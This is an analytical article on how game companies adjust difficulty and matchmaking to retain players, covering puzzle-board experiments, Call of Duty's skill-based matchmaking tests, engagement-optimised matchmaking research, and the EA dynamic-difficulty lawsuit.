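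Each midnight, the system counted how many rounds a player had played in the past seven days. Players who were past level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds qualified for easier boards for the next 24 hours. The smallest adjustment made it 20% more likely that neighbouring pieces would share a colour, and 10% more likely that the board would include special pieces that clear several others at once. For people who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%. About 330,000 players qualified between June 11 and August 3. The company randomly assigned 41.8% of them to the adjusted version and left the rest on standard boards.

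The clearest comparison comes from each player's first day in the experiment, because from the second day on, the amount of help depended on how the player had responded to earlier help.

| First-day result | Standard boards | Easier boards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds per player | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed per player | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
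| Played again within 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Chance of using an extra in a round | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Chance of using coins in a round | 0.78% | 0.74% |
| Chance of spending real money in a round | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

In any given round, players on easier boards needed extras less and used them about 11% less often, and their use of coins fell by about 5%. According to the paper's abstract, an easier game significantly decreases purchases in the same round, but this holds only for extras and coins. The chance of paying real money in a round did not change measurably. Because these players also played more rounds, they made about a fifth more real-money purchases that day.

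Over the following 30 days, they were active on about one more day than the control group, played about ten more rounds, and reached level 44 on average instead of 42. They also spent more. Ascarza and colleagues estimate the additional revenue at $0.07 per player in one passage and $0.08 in another, with roughly a fifth coming from advertising. They used typical advertising rates and an average purchase of $4.21 because the company did not share its advertising income. A summary from Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, mistakes the two sources' shares of this additional revenue for growth rates, reporting that advertising revenue rose 21% and purchases rose by up to 79%.

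Gates help explain the extra spending. Among players stopped at a gate, the chance of paying real money to get through rose from 0.105% to 0.124% per round, and the chance of using coins rose from 0.55% to 0.63%. Ascarza and colleagues argue that people who have been making progress are keener to continue when something stops them. Making the game easier therefore increased the company's income from gates it had built itself.

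### Players who pay and players who are stuck

Players who had bought something before level 20 played more when given the easier boards, by about the same amount as everyone else. But they brought in more than twice the average additional revenue, 94% of it from purchases. Only about 4% of players in the data spent any money.

Players who had failed many times on their current level showed the opposite pattern. Easier boards increased their play by more than average, but generally did not increase their spending by more than average, except at gates. They were the least profitable group in the study. A company that offered help only where it raised revenue most would therefore favour past spenders over the most stuck players. The company in the study favoured neither group, because its rule used only recent activity. But Ascarza and colleagues present these differences as a way for companies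 to choose whom to target.

The experiment included only people who had been playing little. Ascarza and colleagues found no group of these players that easier boards harmed, but they could not test the company's most active players. Someone who plays 100 rounds a week may want a harder game, or may put up with one and pay for extras, so harder boards could still make the company money from such players.

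### Falling play time as a warning

Both of these systems use records of past activity, whereas Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, tried to detect a player's loss of interest during the game. Their program divides a challenge, such as a fight or a race, into equal periods and measures how long the person plays in each. If play time keeps falling within one challenge, the program treats the challenge as too hard and eases it. If average play time keeps falling from one challenge to the next, the program treats the game as too easy and makes it harder. It doesn't monitor play at the start of the game or during the first attempts at a challenge, when people are usually motivated enough to continue.

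In a role-playing game, the program might weaken the enemies or strengthen the player's teammates. It doesn't change the player's own displayed attributes, because that would reveal the adjustment, but it can slightly raise the hidden chance that the player's attacks will hit.

People may play less for reasons other than difficulty. Mi and Gao list several reasons for leaving a game, including its cost, a lack of free time and friends who have quit. A system that responds to falling play time could give weaker enemies to a student who is playing less because of exams, even if the student didn't find the old ones too strong.

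Mi and Gao tested the method on 100 people aged 19 to 29, who played seven games from different genres over six weeks. Everyone tried three versions of each game. One had no adjustment, one monitored play time and changed the overall skill of the computer-controlled characters, and the full version changed specific settings such as enemy health. Average play time was 181 minutes without adjustment, 215 with the simpler version and 237 with the full one. Average scores on the Game Engagement Questionnaire were 16.4, 18.8 and 21.2, respectively.

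The increases were consistent across genres, but the statistics provide less evidence about individuals than a sample of 100 suggests. Mi and Gao's main test, which ranks the three versions, gave a value of 14 for both play time and questionnaire scores. That is the maximum for seven cases, so the test appears to have compared seven genre averages instead of 100 people. The questionnaire covers immersion, presence, flow and absorption. A player so absorbed that they miss a night's sleep could get a high score, so a higher score does not establish that the adjustment was good for the players.

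### Different odds on the same level

Two people on the same level of one of these games may have different chances of winning without knowing it. Suppose one has played 25 rounds this week and gets standard boards, while the other has played ten and gets easier ones. If their chances match the averages in Ascarza and colleagues' experiment, the first wins 37% of rounds and the second 51%. On average, the first will fail 1.7 times before winning and the second about once. At 30 minutes per life, the first player's lost lives take 52 minutes to replace and the second's take 29. If the first player buys an extra to get past the level, they are paying for help that the second received free.

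Game companies are usually wary of charging players different prices for the same item. Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* calls personalised prices "largely a no-no" in games because players react badly to them. Personalised odds can also make a level cost more for some players to pass than for others, but players have no price tag to compare. They can still compare levels, and Ascarza and colleagues mention the many blogs and forums devoted to notoriously hard ones. Someone who reads there that others needed three attempts cannot tell whether those people played better or had easier boards.

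The standard version of Electronic Arts' game did not give every player the same odds either, since the random seed alone could move the chance of winning from 15% to 75%. But luck tends to even out over many rounds, whereas an adjustment system repeatedly gives the better boards to players the company expects to quit. The company can defend this as a handicap, like those that let golfers of different abilities compete, which is reasonable for someone who has been stuck on a level for a week.

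A handicap is supposed to reflect ability, but neither company measured it. Electronic Arts used the level and the number of attempts, which are somewhat related to struggling, while the other company used inactivity. When players qualified for the second company's experiment, they had played an average of 27 rounds on their current level, but half had played seven or fewer, so many were probably not stuck. An expert returning from a two-week holiday would have qualified for the easiest boards, while a weak player who kept trying for 30 rounds a week would have received no help. Anyone who discovered the rule could get easier boards by not playing for a few days.

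### Whether more play means a better game

The companies' case is that a bored or angry player can delete a mobile puzzle and install another for free, so people who keep coming back are presumably enjoying themselves. Competition should then push companies towards games that people like. Todd Green, the president of *Candy Crush Saga*'s maker King, made part of this argument on a panel reported in Pocket Gamer's *Why are we still playing Candy Crush and Subway Surfers in 2026?*. He said that with more games launching than ever, the premium on keeping players will "probably push down the average difficulty of games". Netzer calls the results of his experiment a "win-win".

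The first-day results of that experiment support the companies more strongly than the retention figures alone do. Multiplying rounds by win rates gives an average of 2.0 wins and 3.5 losses per player on standard boards, and 3.5 wins and 3.3 losses on easier boards. Players on easier boards lost slightly fewer rounds even though they played more, so the extra play cannot have come from making them retry levels they kept failing.

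Players who win more are not necessarily glad they spent the time. Columbia Business School says in its summary that the approach increases players' enjoyment, but the experiment recorded only play and purchases, and nobody asked the players. Xue and colleagues did not ask theirs either. Neither study measured wellbeing, such as whether people slept less or later regretted the hours or the money. Jarma Montoya and colleagues note that using performance data to maximise engagement has drawn criticism as a limited view of difficulty. In the coin-game experiments by Cutting and colleagues, making the opponent easier changed neither enjoyment nor the choice to play on, so a company cannot assume that easier boards will always make people enjoy a game more or keep playing.

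People can also return for reasons other than enjoyment, such as habit, a gate that is about to open, or reluctance to abandon a game they have paid for.

The objective is also a reason for doubt. The Electronic Arts formula counts frustration only through the chance that it will make someone leave. In the invented example of an early attempt, the formula favored a likely loss. Guo found that players were eager to retry after failures, and that eagerness would make the formula favor a loss more strongly. The same problem arises when online games choose opponents to keep people playing.

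Mobilegamer.biz's *This creator says he decompiled Block Blast, Candy Crush and Subway Surfers* (October 2026) reported on videos by the data scientist Ayo Omolewa, who says he reconstructed how popular games work from their code. Omolewa alleges that *Block Blast* gets easier until players are doing well, then gives them a practically impossible level so that they fail and have to watch an advertisement. He also alleges that King makes *Candy Crush Saga* harder for people who are playing too well, and uses a measure of how close they came to winning to decide which offers and advertisements to show them.

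In November, Mobilegamer.biz's *New ‘decompilation’ videos allege Monopoly Go borrows from slot machines* (2026) covered Omolewa's claim that *Royal Kingdom* contains a harder second copy of each of its 5,400 levels, with fewer moves and a rule that gives players pieces they cannot match. He reports testing one level over 400 games and winning 52% of them with the rule off and 12% with it on. He also claims that when players run out of moves, the game charges $0.99 to continue if they have never paid before and $6.99 if they have.

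Nobody has independently verified these claims, and the companies had not answered Mobilegamer.biz's requests for comment when the articles appeared. Even if the harder copies exist in the code, that would not show who receives them or how often. The allegations are compatible with Ascarza and colleagues' results, because a company could make the game easier for people who are losing interest and harder for committed players who are likely to stay and pay.

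More play is therefore reasonable evidence of a better game when players are also winning more and can easily leave, as in the experiment with easier boards. It is much weaker evidence when the extra rounds may be retries. A company could learn more by surveying random samples of both groups in an A/B test, including people who had since quit, and asking whether they were glad they had spent the time playing. It could also return the treated players to standard boards and see how they cope. Ascarza and colleagues leave that experiment to future research, but suggest that easier boards may keep people from developing the skill they will need later.

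## Call of Duty and matching players by skill

When people play against each other online, the difficulty depends on their opponents, so making a match easier for one side makes it harder for the other. A puzzle game doesn't have this constraint, because the company can give one player an easier board without affecting anyone else. In online matches, the company adjusts the challenge mainly by choosing who plays whom. Skill-based matchmaking chooses a player's opponents and teammates partly by their estimated skill, usually so that both sides have a similar chance of winning.

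Players of *Call of Duty*, Activision's series of military shooters, have argued for years about matching players by skill. In Team Deathmatch, one of the series' most popular modes, two teams compete to score the most kills. The series has a separate Ranked Play mode for serious competition, but Activision also considers skill when matching players in the ordinary modes, and many players complain that this makes every match tense. According to Call of Duty's official blog, matchmaking has taken skill into account since at least 2007.

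### How Activision measures skill

Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), a white paper on the role of skill, describes how the company estimates players' skill. After a match, the system scores each player's performance and compares everyone in the match, regardless of team. It then updates each player's skill value, with larger changes for less likely results, as in the logistic model. The skill value of someone who plays well on the losing team can still rise. Hours played and items unlocked don't affect it.

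Total kills alone is a poor measure of performance in Team Deathmatch. Many players finish with the same number, so the system has little basis for ranking them. It also ignores survival. A player with 10 kills and one death has done better than one with 10 kills and 20 deaths.

Dividing kills by deaths fixes both problems but is easy to manipulate. Some players deliberately play badly to lower their rating and get weaker opponents, which *Call of Duty* players call "reverse boosting". Someone with 10 kills and 10 deaths has a ratio of 1, but if they also blow themselves up 10 times, it falls to 0.5. Activision's next candidate counts only deaths caused by enemies, so self-inflicted deaths no longer lower the score. But a player with 10 kills and one death gets the same score whether they played the whole match or joined in the last minute. Reverse boosters can also still stand in the open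 and let the enemy shoot them.

Reverse boosting does more harm than losing on purpose to get easier computer enemies in a single-player game, which affects nobody else. A reverse booster lets down their teammates while losing and then beats weaker players who expected a fair match.

Activision says it keeps revising its skill measures for each mode, but it doesn't disclose them. Secrecy makes reverse boosting harder, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the measures undervalue some players, such as those who help their team without getting many kills.

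### Connection and waiting time come first

When Activision matches players, it ranks connection quality first and waiting time second. Skill comes after them, alongside factors such as recently played maps and whether a person uses a controller or a mouse. An even match is little use to players if it takes ten minutes to find or if their shots register late.

Every five seconds, the system tries to match everyone who is searching. It looks for nearby players with similar skill and the same type of controls, then checks whether each is an acceptable match for the others. In one of Activision's examples, a player at the 65th percentile of skill can be matched with players between the 55th and 75th. The system therefore won't match that player with someone at the 50th, even though the second player's own range includes the 65th. Another rule limits the gap between the best and worst players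 in the match. Both skill limits loosen as people wait, and they do so faster than the limit on connection quality. A player may therefore get a much less even match at a quiet hour than in the evening.

Matching is harder when friends play together, because Activision lets people of any skill form a party outside Ranked Play. If an average player joins someone in the top 1%, the expert will outclass average opponents, and expert opponents will outclass the average player. The system aims for the middle of the party's skill range and tries to find other parties with a similarly wide gap.

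Once it has enough players, the system divides them into teams. Twelve players who each joined alone can form two teams of six in 462 ways, and the system checks them all to find the split with the smallest difference in total skill. For this step it uses the underlying skill values instead of percentiles, because equal differences in percentile don't correspond to equal differences in skill. If skill follows a normal distribution, the gap between the 89th and 99th percentiles is more than four times the gap between the 50th and 60th.

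Small differences in skill can make a match uneven. Activision calculates that if eleven players are at the 50th percentile and one is at the 80th, the stronger player's team has a better than 70% chance of winning. No way of splitting those twelve players into teams makes the match even, so the system has to control who enters the match as well as how it splits them.

### The 2024 test

In early 2024, Activision tested looser skill limits in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. It assigned half the players in North America to the looser version and left the rest on the standard system. Both versions still used skill to match players. After a month, Activision divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared each group across the two versions.

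| Measure | Change under looser skill limits |
|---|---|
| Players returning within 14 days | Down for the bottom 90%, up for the top 10% |
| Quitting during a match | Up for 80% of players, down for the top 10% |
| Team Deathmatch games won by more than 30 points | Up at every skill level |
| Kills per minute | Down for the bottom 20–30%, little changed for the next 60%, up for the top 10% |

The best players got more kills, came back more often and quit less. The weakest did worse on every measure. More surprisingly, players in the middle killed about as many opponents as before but were less likely to return. Lopsided matches may have put them off even though their own scores barely changed.

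Some press reports mistook the share of players affected for the size of the effect. GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking* reported that the quit rate "rose by 80%", and Dexerto's *Activision defends skill-based matchmaking in CoD* made the same mistake. Activision's statement was that quitting rose for 80% of players. That would be true if the quit rate had gone from 10% of matches to 11% in eight of the ten groups, whereas a rise of 80% would have taken it to 18%. Likewise, return rates fell for 90% of players, not by 90%. The 90% figure is also based on group averages. A smaller share of players returned in nine of the ten groups, but many individuals in those groups would have returned under either system.

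The white paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts. Activision concedes that the drop in returning players "may appear small" but argues that it would compound. If the weakest players leave, those just above them become the weakest, start losing more and leave too, until only experts remain. In a separate test in the 2019 *Modern Warfare*, looser matching also reduced the number of people playing and increased quitting, which makes the 2024 result more credible. Activision forecasts that removing skill entirely would rapidly shrink the player population within a few months, but this is an extrapolation, because a month-long test can't show the whole process.

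The company also tried tighter limits in *Modern Warfare III*. Quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players had a worse experience, and Activision did not adopt the change. It seems to have given some weight to the top tenth rather than simply choosing what most players responded to best, but it doesn't explain how much weight or why.

The white paper also leaves out details that would help outsiders judge the test, such as the number of participants. It defers the question of what happened when friends from the two halves played together. Activision also sorted people by their average skill value during the test rather than before it. If looser matching changed those values or how long people stayed, the groups being compared may have contained somewhat different kinds of players.

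TechRadar's *Modern Warfare 3 players are less likely to play the game* reported that Activision ran the test without telling participants. Telling them beforehand could have changed how they behaved, since many players already had strong views on skill-based matchmaking. But Activision could have announced the test without revealing who was in which half.

Activision also concedes that it has no direct measure of fun, so it infers fun from how long people keep playing, how often they quit, match results and player surveys. The surveys make this better evidence than the puzzle companies had. Activision has found that people report less fun when quitting and one-sided matches are more common. But the white paper gives no survey results for the 2024 test, so the claim that looser matching made the game less fun is only supported if those earlier correlations held during the test.

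### Choosing opponents to prevent churn

Activision's matchmaker limits differences in skill, and the company uses experiments to decide how strict the limits should be. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed engagement optimized matchmaking, a system that predicts how each possible match would affect a player's chance of leaving and chooses opponents accordingly. Several of the researchers worked at Electronic Arts, including Xue, who also worked on its puzzle system.

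The method has three parts. A skill model predicts the chance of each result if two players meet. A churn model predicts how likely each of them is to stop playing after that result. The system then adds the two players' risks:

expected departures = Σ P(result) × [risk to player A after that result + risk to player B after that result]

Finally, it searches for the set of pairs that gives the lowest total across everyone waiting.

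Recent results affect these risks in ways that a skill estimate misses. In a popular Electronic Arts game, Chen and colleagues found these shares of players stopping for at least seven days:

| Last three results, in order | Stopped playing |
|---|---:|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose four people are waiting for a match. Two are strong players who have each lost twice in a row, and two are weak players who have each won twice. A skill-based system pairs strong with strong and weak with weak, so each player has a 50% chance of winning, ignoring draws. One strong player wins after two losses and the other loses a third time, and their risks of leaving add up to 7.75%. The weak players' risks add up to 8.6%. The total for all four is 16.35%, or 0.1635 expected departures.

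The engagement system would pair each strong player with a weak one. If the strong player wins 80% of such matches, each pair's combined risk of leaving is 0.8 × (2.65 + 4.9) + 0.2 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.8%, and the total falls to 15.6%. Across 1,000 players in the same situation, about two fewer would leave. But the weak players' chance of winning would drop from 50% to 20%. The system selects them to lose because they have recently won, so a loss raises their risk of leaving less than it would raise the strong players'.

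Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-against-one matches. With between 200 and 500 players waiting, it kept about 0.7% more people playing on average over the next eight hours than skill-based matching did. With only 100 waiting, it did slightly worse. They argue that the benefit would grow to 15% for people who play 20 matches, because 1.007 to the power of 20 is about 1.15. But in the simulation, about 52% of players continued after each match. At that rate, only about two in a million would still be playing after 20 matches. Real players differ, and the keenest stay much longer, but the 15% figure has little relevance to the typical player.

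The simulation also couldn't show whether players would notice. A weak player who kept meeting experts after every short run of wins might suspect the system, and the churn model included no data on how suspicious players behave. Chen and colleagues mention that a company could change the objective from retention to playing time "or even spending".

Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, derived a similar policy mathematically. In their simplest model, players have one of two skill levels and leave only after a losing streak. The best policy takes low-skilled players who would stay after another loss and matches as many of them as possible with high-skilled players who would leave after one. A beginner who wins can therefore face a much harder next match even if the system's estimate of their skill hasn't risen.

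The later journal version, also called *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, includes a case study of an online chess platform and finds that the optimal policy can raise engagement by 4% to 6% over skill-based matching. The publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), identifies the platform as Lichess, puts the number of matches at 5.4 million, and quotes Lei as saying that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". The 4% to 6% gain comes from applying a model to match records, so it depends on the model being right about why people leave.

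Some companies have gone beyond simulation. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a matchmaking system designed to increase engagement and reports its online deployment in two games. There is no comparable evidence for *Call of Duty*. Activision's white paper describes limits on skill gaps but no model of when an individual player is likely to leave.

A losing streak is poor evidence that a company has rigged someone's matches. Activision points out that about 3% of players will lose five matches in a row even if they have a 50% chance of winning each one, because the odds of five straight losses are 1 in 32. In a game with a million players, that is about 31,000 people, and each could easily suspect manipulation.

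### Two ideas of a fair match

Players who argue about skill-based matchmaking often mean different things by fairness. Some think a match is fair if everyone has a reasonable chance of winning. Others think the system should treat everyone alike and let better players win more often, as in an open tournament where a newcomer may face the champion in the first round.

Under the first idea, a beginner's enjoyment matters as much as an expert's, and weaker players don't have to be easy targets for stronger ones. The objection, which also applies to *Minibal*, is that a player who improves faces stronger opponents and may win no more often than before.

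Under the second idea, players who practice earn easier wins, and a high win rate is a sign of skill. But in a two-team game without draws, every win is also a loss for the other team. If skilled players win 60% of the time because of loose matching, less skilled players must win less than half. Defenders of open matching can reply that competition involves this, and that people who want even contests can play in ranked modes. But a beginner who has just bought the game may not feel they agreed to those terms by playing the ordinary mode.

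Activision's system is a compromise that still leaves better players with a clear advantage. Its white paper compares how players finished in two *Call of Duty* games, ranking everyone in a match by kills and deaths per minute. In the game with little skill matching, players in the weakest tenth finished in the bottom half of Team Deathmatch matches nearly 90% of the time. In the game with tighter matching, this fell to about 75%, compared with the 50% expected under perfect matching. Some of the drop could come from other changes between the two games.

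The company tested another compromise that protected the weakest 25% of players and loosened matching for everyone else. Within two weeks, fewer people were playing, quitting had risen and total hours had fallen. This suggests that protecting only beginners isn't enough, because average players can also lose lopsided matches.

In 2024, the Call of Duty team said it had considered letting players choose a playlist, or menu of modes, that ignored skill. It expected weaker and average players to avoid it, leaving strong players to face one another. If so, the easy wins that some skilled players want depend on opponents who would not choose to play in those matches. The prediction is less persuasive when matching that ignores skill is the default, because people often press the first button on the menu without considering how the system will choose their opponents.

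A player can lose five matches in a row even if the odds were even in each one. In *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games*, Li, Qu and Xu (2026) treat the fairness of a match beforehand and the equality of results afterwards as separate goals to optimise together. These goals can conflict, because to make up for five losses, a system would have to give the player better than even odds in the next match and the opponent worse.

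Matchmaking designed purely to keep players from quitting satisfies neither idea of fairness. It deliberately creates uneven matches, and it doesn't reward skill consistently, because two equally good players get different opponents if one is more likely to leave. It has real benefits that a company could cite in its defense, since more people stay and everyone finds matches faster, but the players who supply the easy wins are worse off without knowing it.

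### Open matchmaking in Black Ops 7

In October 2025, Activision and its studio Treyarch moved towards the second idea. Players had tried an "Open" playlist with little skill matching in the beta (public trial) of *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*. Treyarch announced that the finished game would have "minimal skill consideration" by default, PC Gamer reported. According to Destructoid, skill would still be an important factor in one rotating playlist and in the planned Ranked Play.

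Some players who were not experts also welcomed the change. In Windows Central's *Call of Duty* (2025), a writer who had mostly felt protected by skill matching came to love the open version after "some initial woes". After launch, many players felt that the live game did not match the beta. Dot Esports reported that Treyarch insisted the core matchmaking logic was unchanged. Players could compare their own matches but could not check the code.

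Activision changed the system again in July 2026, announcing a new one for several playlists that was "inspired by those classic games" from earlier in the series. GamesRadar+'s *Activision admits Call of Duty matchmaking used to be better* quotes the post. *Black Ops 7* would also keep its Open playlists. When players asked how the new system differed from Open, Activision listed "smarter team balancing", a wide variety of matches, fuller matches and a better experience for friends of different abilities. Mahmoud quotes this explanation in *Call of Duty offers 'clarity' on new matchmaking system* and notes that it lacks specifics. Activision didn't say how much skill counted in the new system compared with Open.

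Mahmoud presented the change as a further reduction in the role of skill, while Andrew Highton of the news site Insider Gaming later wrote that Treyarch had been moving back towards skill matching. In August posts quoted in Insider Gaming's *Modern Warfare 4 Beta Matchmaking Will Use 'New System'*, Activision denied that the new system was a return to the tighter matching of recent games, but it also argued against Open. It compared Open with Standard matchmaking from the launch of *Black Ops 7* to its fourth season of updates, and gave results for 80% of players. Under Open, those players won 5.3% less often, got 14.4% fewer kills per minute, quit 32.7% more often and rated matches "Not Fun" 59.2% more often.

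The ratings are valuable because they record players' own judgements, which the 2024 white paper did not report for its test. But Activision published only relative changes, so a 59.2% increase could mean that "Not Fun" ratings rose from 5% to 8% of the total, or from 25% to 40%. Activision also didn't say in the posts whether it had assigned people to the two systems at random. If players chose their own playlists, some of the difference may come from who chose Open, or from its maps and modes.

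The figures for 80% of players also allow an estimate for the other 20%. Suppose the larger group won half its matches under Standard and everyone played equally often. A 5.3% drop would leave them winning about 47%, and the remaining players would have to win about 61%. Supporters of open matching want skill to be rewarded in this way, and the extra losses would be shared among four times as many players.

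Activision also said that quitting rose by 141% on a popular playlist that used a single map, Nuketown, and that its "most competitive players" were leaving one match in three. This is harder to explain, because the best players in the 2024 test quit less when Activision loosened matching. The Nuketown players may have been leaving matches that looked difficult to find easier ones, or the playlist may have attracted less patient players, but Activision didn't give a reason in its posts.

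Activision also defended the new system with before-and-after figures. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet*, the company said that quitting had fallen in every skill group since July, by 41% for more than half of players, and that waiting times were down. The fifth season also brought other changes to the game, so the drop in quitting can't all be credited to matchmaking. Players disputed the claim about waiting times and pointed to a video in which the YouTuber TheXclusiveAce tested them and found that they had risen.

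### Modern Warfare 4

Activision promised that the beta of the next game, *Modern Warfare 4*, would include both systems. The patch notes from Call of Duty (2026) confirm that players could choose an "Open Moshpit" alongside the ordinary Quick Play. But when the full game's multiplayer began to go live on October 22, players found no playlist labelled Open. *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Doesn't Have Open Matchmaking Playlist* (Highton, 2026) reported that every playlist used the "Standard" system from the beta.

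A day later, *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?* (Highton, 2026) partly corrected the first report's reading of the missing label. TheXclusiveAce and other players had found that the "Popular Modes" playlists seemed to behave like open matchmaking. Groups of players stayed together from one match to the next, and their abilities varied more. Highton noticed the same persistent groups in Team Deathmatch. Activision had not announced any of this.

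The players' evidence is suggestive but limited. A company can keep a group together after a match however it chose the group, so keeping it together doesn't by itself show that skill counts for less. The wider range of ability is better evidence, but players can judge it only from results and what they can find out about their opponents. Meanwhile, complaints that skill matching was too strong continued. In *Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Chief Addresses Matchmaking Backlash*, Webb (2026) quotes the head of multiplayer at Infinity Ward, the game's studio, on whether it could get matchmaking right: "I don't know if there's perfecting it."

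## Telling players that difficulty is adjusted

Activision says openly that it matches *Call of Duty* players by skill, so the argument there is about how much skill should count. Electronic Arts and some players of its sports games disagreed about whether the games adjusted difficulty at all.

### The Ultimate Team lawsuit

Ultimate Team is a mode in Electronic Arts' *FIFA* football, *Madden NFL* and *NHL* games where people build a team from cards that represent real athletes. Each card has a rating out of 99. People buy the cards in packs without knowing what is in them, and the best cards are rare, so building a strong team can take many packs.

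On November 9, 2020, three Californians sued the company in federal court. Their complaint, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), alleged that hidden software sometimes made a 90-rated athlete perform like a lower-rated one. Owners of good teams would then underestimate their teams and buy more packs. The plaintiffs also argued that everyone who bought the games had overpaid, because a sports simulation that steers its results is worth less than one that doesn't. They asked to represent all American buyers since November 2016.

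The complaint contains no measurements from matches. It relies on a patent and on "information and belief", the legal phrase for allegations plaintiffs can't make from their own knowledge. The patent, *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), describes a program that predicts how likely a player is to quit and changes a variable in the game accordingly. In some versions the player can't detect the change. Aghdaie and colleagues contrast this with racing games that speed up a struggling driver's car, which players often notice.

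Four of the seven inventors also worked on the match-three system that Xue and colleagues described, in which players could not tell whether a board had been chosen for them or had come up by chance. The company had therefore hidden difficulty adjustment in at least one game, so the suspicion was reasonable. But a patent doesn't establish which products use the invention.

Electronic Arts called the claims "baseless" when the plaintiffs filed them, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Class action lawsuit accuses EA of adjusting difficulty to encourage loot box purchases*. The plaintiffs voluntarily dropped the case on February 11, 2021, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. In its statement *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, Electronic Arts said it had given them detailed technical information and let them speak to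 its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team had no difficulty adjustment. It said the patented technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be".

No court ruled on the allegations. The plaintiffs' withdrawal counts in Electronic Arts' favour, because they had seen the company's evidence and stood to gain from winning. But only the company has described that evidence, and plaintiffs can drop a case for other reasons, such as the cost of continuing. GamingBolt's *EA Lawsuit Involving Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Has Been Dismissed* (2021) reported that, as part of the dismissal, the company vowed not to use the technology. The company's statement includes the promise but doesn't present it as a condition of the dismissal.

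The denial is also firmer for some modes than for others. For Ultimate Team matches, Electronic Arts ruled out "anything similar" to automatic adjustment. For the three series as a whole, it ruled out "DDA technology" (dynamic difficulty adjustment) but did not say whether that term covers simpler methods. The complaint had separately alleged that computer-controlled athletes might get extra speed to catch up with a player who was far ahead. One of the plaintiffs had bought *Madden* for a son who played it alone.

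Weeks after the case ended, the US patent office published another application from the same inventors. GameSpot's *EA Patent On Adaptive Difficulty System Outlines Ways To Keep You Playing Longer* found nothing new in it and repeated the company's statement that its sports series don't use the system. The application doesn't contradict that denial, because a company can keep a patent for use in other games, but it gave suspicious players no reassurance.

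### Why players could not check

Players had been posting videos of bizarre misses for years as proof of hidden adjustments. Rock Paper Shotgun's writer found a number of them "wildly unconvincing". The videos are hard to judge because a 90-rated striker who misses an open goal looks the same whether the cause is bad luck, a badly timed button press or a hidden adjustment.

Better records would not have helped much. Suppose the striker normally scores from 40% of a certain kind of chance, and a hidden adjustment cuts this to 35%. To have an 80% probability of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, someone would need to record almost 1,500 such chances with the adjustment on and as many with it off. The company could make this comparison in an afternoon, but players can't because nobody outside the company knows when the adjustment is on, or whether it exists.

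The denial was just as hard to check. Players could not inspect the code, and the company's statement omits the technical information the company gave the *FIFA* and *Madden* plaintiffs. Participants in Activision's unannounced matchmaking test also had no reliable way to detect it from their own matches. In their complaint, the *FIFA* and *Madden* plaintiffs said they would have no way to determine whether future versions used difficulty adjustment. They wanted the court to make the company stop using it or disclose it. Disclosure would at least have given players a definite claim that a court or regulator could test.

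### Telling players about real and imaginary adjustments

Companies have a good reason to keep difficulty adjustment secret if telling players about it ruins the game for them. Denisova and Cairns (2019) tested whether it does in *Player experience and deceptive expectations of difficulty adaptation in digital games*. In two experiments, they told some participants about adjustments that did not exist.

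In the first experiment, 120 people played a game in which a boy shoots zombie toys for points during what looks like a 90-second round. For half of them, the timer ran faster or slower depending on how their score compared with the average, so weaker players had more time. The other half had an ordinary timer. Within each half, the researchers told a third of the players nothing about the timer, told another third that it would adjust to their performance, and told the rest how it would adjust. This meant that 40 people with an ordinary timer were wrongly told that it would adjust. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about immersion, the sense of being deeply involved in a game.

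The second experiment used a different game and a more conventional adjustment. Sixty people spent 20 minutes collecting sweets from monsters over five levels. For half of them, the program changed the heroine's health, the strength of her attacks and the distance at which monsters noticed her. It made the next level harder for players who had collected most of the sweets and made a level easier after each death. The researchers told half the players in each group that the difficulty would adapt.

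The table shows how much of the variation in immersion scores each factor accounted for, excluding variation due to the other factors.

| Experiment | Real adjustment | Being told about one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zombie toys, 120 people | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Sweets and monsters, 60 people | 16.0% | 14.5% |

Both factors increased immersion in both games. The effect of being told did not depend significantly on whether the statement was true. In the longer game, this effect was still present after 20 minutes, although Denisova and Cairns had expected it to fade as players noticed that nothing was adapting to them.

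This resembles a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient that makes patients feel better because they expect it to. In earlier work by the same researchers, people played a game that did not adapt, but credited the supposed artificial intelligence with improving their performance and enjoyment. Ordinary play can easily seem to confirm this belief. A player who survives a difficult fight can think the game got easier, and if they lose the next one, they can think it detected their improvement and got harder.

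Denisova and Cairns suggest that hearing about an adjustment made players more curious and so more mentally involved. Their second experiment supports this less well than they say. They report a p-value of 0.008 for the effect on mental involvement, but the test statistic printed beside it, 3.17, corresponds to about 0.08, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. In both experiments, players who heard about an adjustment did report feeling more in control and less aware of their surroundings, though some may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would like the new feature and rated the game accordingly.

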